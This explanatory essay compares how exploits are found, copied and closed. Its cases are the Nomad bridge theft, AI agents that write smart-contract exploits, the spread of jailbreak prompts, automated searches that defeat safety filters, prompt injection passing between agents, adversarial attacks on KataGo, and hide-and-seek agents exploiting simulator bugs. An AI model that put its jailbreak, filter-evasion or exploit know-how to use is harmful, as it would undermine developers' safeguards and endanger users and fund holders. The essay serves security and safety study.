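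On 21 June 2022 Nomad updated its code and introduced a flaw that let people withdraw assets without authorisation. Nobody is known to have used it for 41 days. The security firm Halborn dates the first thefts to 21:32:31 UTC on 1 August, when four transactions in a single block each took 100 wrapped bitcoin, a token that tracks bitcoin's price. Copying those transactions took almost no skill. As word spread, the bridge received hundreds of nearly identical ones, according to the complaint that the US Federal Trade Commission later brought, the FTC's *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc.*

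CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* reports that the looting took about four hours. Halborn counted 960 transactions, or about one every 15 seconds, and the bridge's holdings fell from $190.7 million to $1,794. The FTC values the stolen assets at about $186 million.

Estimates of the number of copiers vary. *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024), a study of ways to detect attacks on bridges, identified 962 malicious transactions that sent assets to 561 addresses. The security firm PeckShield counted about 300 addresses, as reported in The Block's *Nomad's $190 million bridge exploit drew hacking feeding frenzy of 300 addresses*. The number of people is uncertain because one person can control many addresses. PeckShield also found that 41 addresses took $152 million, or 80% of the total.

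CertiK describes the copiers as hackers, bots and members of the public, so the four hours include both human and automated copying. The exact copying lag is unknown because the four transactions in the first block may have come from one thief or several, but it was at most a few hours and possibly much less.

The FTC alleges that Nomad first heard of the theft from a social media user, and that its lead engineers debated whether the screenshots were fake. The bridge had no switch that could halt it at once, so the company had to rely on an engineer who was on a plane and sent pieces of code through a chat. By the time Nomad shut the bridge down, it was empty. Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025) reports that the company settled the case in December 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations.

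The Nomad exploit stopped paying because the money ran out. Each copier could use the flaw as easily as the first thief, but they were all drawing on one pool of money, so each theft left less for the others, which isn't true of most software flaws. A copier who waited an hour risked finding nothing left, so everyone had a reason to hurry. Some of the copiers were white hats who took money to keep it from the others, and Nomad recovered about $37.5 million.

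### AI agents that find flaws in smart contracts

The copiers at Nomad needed somebody to find the flaw first, and AI agents can now do some of this work. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that lets a language model read a contract's code, write a possible exploit and test it on a private copy of the blockchain. If the exploit fails, the model gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, up to five attempts in all. A1 reports an exploit only if it makes a profit in the test.

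This test removes much of the usual work of sorting real flaws from false alarms. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which describes a later three-agent system, also distinguishes between finding a possible flaw and proving that an attacker could use it. That proof often takes longer in conventional software than in a smart contract, which either pays out in the test or does not.

Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 contracts that attackers had robbed between April 2021 and April 2025. They ran each of six models twice on every contract. At least one model produced a working exploit for 26 of the 36. The exploits earned $9.33 million in simulation, $8.59 million of it from a single incident. On a standard set of 27 incidents, A1 solved 17, while ItyFuzz, an older automated testing tool, solved 10.

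The strongest model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54.2% of its runs. Each run cost $3.59 and took 34 minutes on average. The cheapest models cost about 3 cents a run and succeeded 15% to 18% of the time. Some models may have remembered published accounts of the older attacks. When given contracts that A1 had solved at the first attempt, but with the functions removed, the models usually could not name the flaw, though in a few cases they still could. A1 also succeeded on five incidents that happened after a model's training data ended.

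Half an hour is far longer than the 0.07 seconds APE needed. An AI agent that found a flaw and tried to exploit it through the public network could lose the whole gain to a much simpler program that only copied its transaction. Gervais and Zhou ran A1 on past incidents, so no competitor could copy its transactions.

#### The cost of starting late

To estimate how fast a defender would have to be, Gervais and Zhou measured the attack window in 19 of the incidents, which is the time between a contract becoming exploitable and a thief robbing it. They then paired A1's running times with these windows at random, 100,000 times for each model and each delay, and counted how often A1 would have finished before the thief. The results below also account for runs in which A1 finds no exploit. The second column is o3-pro's results divided by its 54.2% success rate, which gives the chance that A1 finishes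 in time when it does find an exploit.

| Delay before A1 starts | Chance of finishing in time | o3-pro finds the exploit in time | o3 | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 45.3% | 35.8% | 12.7% |
| 6 hours | 70% | 38.1% | 31.2% | 11.0% |
| 12 hours | 55% | 30.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| 1 day | 50% | 27.0% | 21.5% | 7.6% |
| 3 days | 44% | 24.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |
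| 7 days | 39% | 21.0% | 16.6% | 5.9% |

A week's delay cuts o3-pro's chance of success by a little more than half, and about three-quarters of that loss comes in the first day. The fall looks much steeper in the paper's abstract, from 86–89% to 6–21%, because the higher range covers only the chance of finishing in time, while the lower one also includes the chance of finding the exploit.

The second column also roughly shows how long these flaws lasted before a thief used them. About half of the contracts were robbed within a day, so Nomad's 41 days is unusually long. (Gervais and Zhou write that half of the windows exceeded 24 days, but their delay estimates fit only if the figure is about 24 hours.) The sample is small and includes only contracts that somebody eventually robbed, so it misses flaws that nobody has found. The windows also come from a period when attackers mostly lacked such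 agents. Gervais and Zhou warn that attackers with A1 would behave differently, and the old windows would no longer apply.

#### Why attackers can afford more scans

Gervais and Zhou also compare the finances of attackers and defenders who have the same tool. Suppose a scan costs c, a fraction ρ of contracts contain an exploitable flaw worth V, and each side has an even chance of finding it first. An attacker keeps all of V. A defender who reports the flaw receives a bounty, a fraction b of V. The expected profit per scan is then

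attacker: ρV/2 − c

defender: ρbV/2 − c.

Setting each to zero gives the smallest flaw value that covers the cost of searching, which is 2c/ρ for the attacker and 2c/(ρb) for the defender. With a cost of $3 per scan, one flawed contract in 1,000 and a 10% bounty, an attacker breaks even at $6,000 and a defender at $60,000. The gap grows over time because the winner can spend the proceeds on more scans. A $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

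The tenfold gap comes entirely from the size of the bounty, and it applies to independent researchers who scan other people's contracts for a reward. A company that scans its own contract protects the full value and has only one contract to check. It can also scan before the contract goes live, when attackers have nothing to steal. The model is therefore a good reason to raise bounties, but it does not show that defence in general costs ten times as much as attack.

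#### Newer models

Anthropic's December 2025 study tested newer models on a larger scale. According to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company, the models together exploited 51% of the contracts in the study's benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 17 contracts that real attackers had robbed after the model's training data ended, for simulated proceeds of $4.5 million. Adding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 brought the total to $4.6 million. These results are harder to explain by memorization than A1's successes on older incidents.

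Anthropic's researchers also ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts on BNB Smart Chain. The scan cost $3,476, or $1.22 a contract. With everything else unchanged, that price per contract would lower the break-even point in Gervais and Zhou's formula to about $2,400 for attackers and $24,000 for defenders. Cheaper scanning makes smaller flaws profitable for both sides, but the defenders' break-even point remains about ten times the attackers'.

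Success rates have risen as well. EVMbench tests whether agents can find, exploit and repair 117 flaws taken from 40 professional reviews of smart contracts. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex produced working exploits for 71.0% of the flaws, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5. The agents did less well at defence, which requires finding every flaw and keeping the contract running. They often stopped searching after finding one flaw, which can be enough for an attack but not for defence, and their repairs sometimes introduced new bugs.

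Even a correct repair may come too late. Owners usually cannot edit a smart contract after launch, and they can replace or pause it only if they built in a way to do so. Half of the measured windows lasted about a day or less, and Nomad lost nearly everything in four hours, so a pause that works within minutes would probably save more money than a faster patch.

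## Jailbreak prompts shared online

Copying a jailbreak does not use it up, whereas copying the Nomad exploit used up the money there. The finder of a jailbreak therefore loses little by sharing it, except that the model's developer may see it and block it. The most detailed record of how jailbreaks spread comes from 2023, when most of the people sharing them online were amateurs. Since then, researchers have built programs that search for jailbreaks, and developers have added filters that they can update much faster than a model.

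### How prompts spread in 2023

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and 1,405 of them were jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by similarity of wording into 131 clusters, which they called "communities".

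Most clusters of jailbreak prompts soon died out. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, and on average two accounts shared these over 42 days. The larger clusters lasted an average of 208 days and were shared by an average of 24 accounts across seven sources. Shen and colleagues suggest that users pass on and rework the prompts that succeed, while the rest soon disappear.

Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. The earliest large cluster began on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and its variants appeared on other forums and on Discord about a month later. The copying lag was probably much shorter than these lags between platforms, because anyone who read the original post could have used the prompt within minutes.

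One cluster of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites, almost five times as long as usual, and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection, which may have delayed the spread.

Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most active one refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The average length of a jailbreak peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. This may be because users were rewriting their prompts in response to each update.

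### When the prompts stopped working

Five of the prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. But a prompt can stay online long after it stops working, so Shen and colleagues tested prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, using 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. The table shows the share of questions that each version answered.

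| Version of GPT-3.5 | Asked directly | Large clusters, average prompt | Large clusters, best prompt | Other clusters, average prompt | Other clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The June version barely affected the jailbreaks, but the November version stopped most of them. The earliest large cluster first appeared 156 days before the June version and 302 days before the November one. If its prompts followed the average, their closing lag was between five and ten months. The data contain no new prompts from that cluster after 11 October, so users may have noticed it failing a few weeks before the November version came out.

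By November, using a jailbreak worked less well than asking directly. The model answered about 42% of the questions when asked directly, but only 10% when they came with a jailbreak. The direct figure was that high because many of the questions concerned subjects such as political lobbying or legal advice. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 if the sum followed one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves.

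OpenAI had blocked most of the known prompts, but the safeguard was easy to get around. Rewording the most effective blocked prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten attempts to find a wording that worked better than the original. Three prompts from the smaller clusters still worked more than 80% of the time unchanged.

### Why one jailbreak can work on several models

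Developers train their models on much of the same internet text and use similar examples to teach them to refuse harmful requests. A request unlike those examples may therefore get past several models. Researchers call this transfer, and it lets a user reuse a jailbreak on another model without having to find a new one.

Most of the prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection were written for ChatGPT, but the researchers also tried them on five other models. Transfer between models is clearest for questions about illegal activity, because most of the models usually refused these when asked directly.

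| Model | Asked directly | Average prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.3% | 51.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3% | 54.4% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 | 12.7% | 49.3% | 85.3% |
| ChatGLM | 11.3% | 46.8% | 96.7% |
| Vicuna | 6.7% | 52.6% | 90.0% |
| Dolly | 77.3% | 77.2% | 89.3% |

The average prompt worked about half the time on every model except Dolly, which had so little safety training that there was almost nothing to bypass. The averages measure transfer between models better than the best prompt's results do, because the best prompt may differ between models.

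*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Across all 380 pairings, it compared how well jailbreaks transferred with how similarly the two models represented ordinary prompts internally. Jailbreaks always transferred well between models with very similar representations. Results varied between less similar models, but some strong jailbreaks still transferred.

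Jailbreaks can also transfer between models of very different sizes. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a jailbreak generated for a 70-billion-parameter model also worked on one about 560 times smaller. The paper explores whether defenders could use a small model to detect such prompts before they reach the large one. Attackers can use transfer in the opposite direction. In CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 interview, the guest describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that transferred directly to the most advanced systems. An attacker who searches this way can make all the failed attempts on a private computer, where the large model's developer cannot see them.

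Transfer to a new generation of models now looks weaker than it did in 2023. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested four existing attack methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a standard set of 50 harmful requests, and none succeeded on any request. The paper's own method succeeded on 38% of the requests, or 36% according to a second automated judge. This success rate was much lower than on earlier models, and the result came after the researchers had disclosed the method to developers. These figures describe methods for producing jailbreaks, which can outlast any single prompt.

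### Programs that search for jailbreaks

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI relied mainly on training their models to refuse. Both now also use filters, separate models that check what users ask and, in some systems, what the main model answers. Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. It once offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Over seven days, participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats and found only one.

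A program can now do much of this search cheaply. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for two filters then in public use.

| Filter | Date of test | Queries | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 660,000 | $330 |
| OpenAI's input filter, protecting GPT-5 | November 2025 | 800,000 | $210 |

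The program is a search algorithm, not an AI agent, and the prices exclude most of the work. Davies and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent months developing it. They overcame the main model's own refusals with a simple jailbreak that people had found, so the program only had to defeat the filter. The companies had also exempted the researchers' accounts from bans. An ordinary account that triggered so many warnings would probably have lost access before the search finished. The researchers withheld some details to make the method harder to copy.

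The finished jailbreak also worked on harmful questions the program had not used in its search. Only the first attacker has to pay for the search, because anyone who obtains the jailbreak can reuse it for almost nothing. A leak is therefore much more damaging than you would expect from the $330 price.

The method still worked after Davies and colleagues' tests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) applied it to 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models, including the newer Opus 4.6, and checked the results against Anthropic's latest filter, which missed between 92% and 100% of them. The jailbroken models also performed less than 5% worse than normal, so an attacker would lose little answer quality. Blocking one prompt from such a program does not necessarily stop the program from producing another.

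AI models can also run the search themselves. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can jailbreak other models on their own. Attackers who use them need no specialised algorithm and much less expertise than Davies and colleagues did.

### Training a filter on a few examples

Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. A filter is much smaller, and its developer can retrain it without retraining the model. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter could learn to stop a new kind of jailbreak after its developer had seen only a few examples.

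Peng and colleagues' best method starts with one successful jailbreak of each kind. A language model writes up to 1,000 imitations of it, each aimed at a different harmful request. The developer then trains the filter on these imitations and ordinary requests, and adjusts it so it doesn't block many more harmless users than before. Peng and colleagues tested the method against six kinds of jailbreak on three models.

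After training on one example of each kind, the filter cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by 99.6%. The researchers also prepared variants that the filter had not seen, to simulate attackers who adapt to the defence. The filter cut the success rate of these variants by 93.6%. Generating more imitations improved the filter far more than using a better model to write them.

The prompts a filter misses matter more than its error rate suggests. Attackers can see which attempts succeed and share only those, so the prompts in circulation will soon be the ones the filter misses. *DARWIN* (2026) addresses this by continually training a filter against an attacking program that also keeps improving. Its filter caught 95.0% of harmful content on average across nine sets of tests, more than any other filter in the comparison. Attackers could still find and copy the roughly one in 20 harmful items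 it missed.

#### How quickly a filter goes out of date

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested a related method in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using jailbreaks from February to December 2023. They trained one filter on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained a filter every week on its own judgments about the latest prompts, with no new human labels. At a setting that blocked one harmless prompt in 1,000, weekly retraining cut the average share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. Having people label every prompt gave no better results.

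A self-training filter works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. Piet and colleagues found that jailbreaks changed slowly enough in 2023 for such a filter to work, but they expect it to fail against a completely new kind. They therefore built a second detector, which checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer several other harmful questions. It missed more jailbreaks overall than the first filter (4.1%) but caught some unfamiliar ones that the first had missed.

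These results probably overstate how well the filters work. Most of the jailbreaks came from 76 prompts on one website, and Piet and colleagues used the votes each prompt received to estimate how often people were using it on a given day. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the filter or try to get around it. Programs like the one by Davies and colleagues are designed to find what a filter misses, so a filter could go out of date much faster now than it did in 2023.

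Newer systems need very little training to adapt. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reached its best performance against a new wave of jailbreaks after a median of two training updates, although the slowest case took 38. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter in live use that monitors for jailbreaks it has missed. Once the system confirms a new one, three AI agents retrain the filter. Blocking new jailbreaks seems to have taken OpenAI months in 2023.

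#### The wait before a fix begins

None of these experiments measured the closing lag in hours or days. The lag includes the time the developer takes to see the jailbreak, confirm that it works, and train and release the new filter. Peng and colleagues shortened only the training. They assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak by examining the model's answers afterwards, when the attacker already has them.

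Even a public report may not prompt a fix. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher who described several ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July claims that a jailbreak still worked in early December and that the company had not replied to emails. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, the jailbreak still worked more than four months after it was reported, even though a filter can learn from a single example.

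Fixes can also lapse when a developer releases a new model, so OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did better in *For Research Purpose Only*, where it stopped all four older attack methods. OpenAI chose its own jailbreaks and looked only at cyberattacks, so a model can do well on one test and poorly on the other.

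Developers cannot update copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Users can switch off any filter, and a jailbreak that works on their copy will keep working for as long as they keep that copy, so the closing lag has no upper limit.

### How long experts need

The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is a rough measure of how much protection a developer has added. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons and similar dangers in the first model, and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long.

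On the first model, the testers found and applied a jailbreak that was already public, so the 10 minutes is the time needed to copy an exploit. On the second, they had to develop a new one. Much of the 40-fold increase may therefore come from the second developer having blocked the known jailbreaks. Once the new jailbreak existed, someone else could presumably have used it in minutes too.

The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Protection varied greatly between companies and subjects, with biology among the best defended. More capable models were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its safeguards.

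In a more recent test, in spring 2026, the Institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious request about cyberattacks that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version. The two results suggest that a skilled team could still break a leading model within a working day. They do not show that protection has weakened or stood still, because the earlier test, which took seven hours, concerned biology.

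Experts can also break a new defence quickly. Peng and colleagues mention a leading method for making models more robust that people publicly broke within hours of its release. On these figures, finding an exploit takes hours and copying it takes minutes, while closing it takes months in the cases where the lag can be estimated.

### Jailbreaks passed between AI agents

People copied the jailbreaks in all of the cases so far. An agent that reads a jailbreak in a message or on a web page could, in principle, follow it and pass it on to other agents, much as coding agents that share a workspace can copy one another's cheating. In a 2024 simulation, a jailbreak spread this way among up to a million agents, but the simulation measured time in rounds of simulated conversation, not hours on a real network. We found no measurement of how long AI agents take to copy jailbreaks from one another in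 real use.

The closest evidence concerns instructions that people hide on web pages to take control of AI systems that read them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) collected real examples and tested them on a range of models. The instructions worked in 4.2% of trials on small models, 1.2% on large models, and 0.6% on both medium-sized and commercial closed models. The closed models also detected the attempt in a quarter of trials.

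At a success rate of 0.6%, an agent that had obeyed such an instruction would have to show it to about 160 others before one more obeyed, and that agent would have to do the same. An instruction like this would soon stop spreading among agents that each communicate with only a few others. But most of the people who wrote these examples were not trying to make them spread, and a jailbreak from a program like the one by Davies and colleagues might succeed far more often.

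## An attack on Go programs that outlasted its fixes

Users could often get a blocked jailbreak working again by rewording it. Research on the board game Go documents the same problem in more detail. Researchers attacked one Go program, waited for its developer to fix it and attacked it again, several times in two years. An AI program found the original exploit, and people then learned to play it themselves.

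### A weak player that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. The developer David Wu released the Go program KataGo in 2019. It learned by playing against itself and was the strongest freely available Go program when the attacks began. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

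In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with an early, weak version and then facing stronger ones as it improved. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass instead of placing a stone. It lured KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind on points, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the computing that went into KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next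 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the protected version, and the new adversary found a different exploit, which they call the cyclic attack. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, by their estimate 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won all 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo without search and 97% of games at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

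The adversary is a poor Go player, and even amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo only because KataGo makes a particular mistake.

### What KataGo fails to see

A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, and gradually surrounds the ring from outside. A human player would notice the danger and save the ring by capturing the small group inside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

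Wu explained the likely cause in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attack. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so the network sees too few to learn how they behave, and what it learns from other large groups does not carry over well. There are also an enormous number of possible ring positions, which differ in the size of the ring, the state of the stones inside and the number of empty points around each group, among other things. Wu expects any one adversary to settle more or less arbitrarily on one or two of these positions and leave the rest undiscovered.

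### How people and other programs used the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team and an expert Go player, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against KataGo and at least four other leading programs.

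The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These results are still striking for a player that loses to amateurs, but they understate how widely the weakness is shared, because the adversary plans its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and those predictions are often wrong for another program. Pelrine, who understood the idea behind the moves and could adapt it, beat Leela Zero as well as KataGo at 100,000 visits.

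Wang and colleagues do not say how long Pelrine needed, so the copying lag is unknown. KataGo had been public for about three years when the adversary found the attack, and many professionals used it to analyse their games. As far as the researchers know, none of them had used the exploit.

### Training KataGo on the attack

From mid-December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions partway through a cyclic attack. The original adversary's results got steadily worse. Against a version from 17 May 2023, it won about 6% of games when KataGo did not search, and none of 50 games when KataGo used just 32 visits.

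The adversary must have found the attack after June 2022, the date of the KataGo version it was trained to beat. If only the original adversary counts, the attack's closing lag was therefore at most 11 months. But Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring. They presented this result in July 2023, about two months after the improved version came out.

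In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attacks against two later versions. The last column of the table gives the computing needed to train each new attack, excluding the computing used to train the earlier attack it started from.

| KataGo version | Time spent training on ring positions | New attack wins at 4,096 visits | New attack wins with deeper search | Added cost of the attack |
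|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) | 2,223 GPU-days |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) | 1,155 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) | 1,098 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) | 293 GPU-days |

In February 2024, Wu had added positions from the attack on the December version to KataGo's training. The next attack used a larger, oblong ring and did better than the previous one. This does not show that the extra training made KataGo weaker. None of the later attacks matched the original's 97% win rate, and Tseng and colleagues changed how they stepped up the difficulty while training the last attack, which may explain why it needed so little computing. The extra training offered some protection, but each time the attackers could start from their previous program and needed much less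 computing than KataGo's developer had used. On 100 GPUs, 293 GPU-days of computing takes about three days.

Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December version. In the "gift attack", KataGo gives up two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The rule rarely affects real games, and Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same whether or not it applied. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman. It works less well when KataGo searches more, because the mistake shows up within two or three moves.

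### Repeated rounds and a different network

Wu's fix relied on positions that people had picked. Tseng and colleagues therefore tested an automatic version, in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It usually learned to beat that attacker more than 95% of the time, and it kept beating the earlier ones. By the end, it lost only a few percent of games to any attack it had trained on, including the original.

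The ninth attacker, which had trained against the final defender, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used 26% as much computing in total as the defender's. Another attacker started from a very early version of the adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, and it never trained against the intermediate defenders. It developed its own form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits using 5% of the defender's computing, but won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The defence also made the program worse at ordinary Go. With equal search, the unprotected June 2022 version of KataGo beat it in 66% of games.

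The last fix replaced the type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs most likely all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring areas of the board. A ring can cover much of the board, so Wu and others suspected that this design caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program played at the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

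Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. It had done about as badly against other programs it had not trained on, so the low figure is not evidence of a successful defence. After further training, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The test was somewhat unfair to the transformer, which had only 563 GPU-days of training, less than the attack it faced. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots.

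### Where the matter stood in 2026

A network that mixes the two designs may be harder to attack. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues tested one in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, playing 720 games from positions where a ring was already forming. The original adversary's attack succeeded in 24% of games against the mixed network and 70% against a purely convolutional one. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against their network, and all three of Tseng and colleagues' defences also looked good until someone trained new adversaries against them.

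KataGo has since changed its design. According to its project news, the first official release to support transformers came out on 29 July 2026, and the main training run began switching to them in late August. Nobody appears to have published a test of newly trained attacks on the transformer networks.

Reports from human players add little. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) doesn't identify the program version or any games, so Ke may have been describing the attacks of 2022 and 2023. A month earlier, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start and seems to have won by ordinary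 good play, so the match is not evidence about the exploit.

### Opponents that learn together

The adversary trained against copies of KataGo that could not adapt. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) observed what happens when both sides keep learning. They trained simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in an area with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned a reward for staying out of sight and seekers for keeping a hider in view. The agents got no reward for using objects, but they developed six strategies, one after another.

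| Games played so far | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to get over the shelter's walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
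| Later | Hiders | Lock every unused box before building the shelter |

The time each side took to counter the other varied widely. Hiders took about 10 million games to counter the ramps by locking them. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end there, but seekers found a way around the locked ramps after another 270 million games. In a separate measurement, agents took 132 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach the locked-ramp stage, so the number of games is only a rough guide.

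Box riding, which the researchers call "surfing", exploits the physics simulator. An agent can push itself along even when it is off the ground, so a seeker that stands on a box and grips it moves the box too. Some hiders also fled the play area behind a shield of boxes, and agents exploited other small errors in the simulated physics.

Locking the boxes stopped the seekers from riding them but left the error in the simulator. Teams of one or two hiders also often ran out of time to lock every box, and the hiders' average reward kept falling. The hiders could only make the exploit harder to use, while a programmer could have removed it by changing how the simulator handles an agent on top of a box.

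Learning opponents helped in hide-and-seek because the seekers' new strategies came up often enough in training for the hiders to learn a response. KataGo also trained against an improving opponent, itself, but that opponent rarely built rings. Go is also a larger game. Baker and colleagues thought their simple world probably allowed only six strategies, whereas nine rounds of attack and defence in Go covered only a tiny part of the possible ring positions.

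### What counts as closed

The rule against early passing worked because it blocked the losing move itself, whatever the adversary did to provoke it. KataGo also trained on examples of ring positions, but its network did not learn the general principle from them. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result outside games, for a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak spot. Filters that learn from known jailbreaks also struggle with new variants, while a mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a whole class of software flaws.

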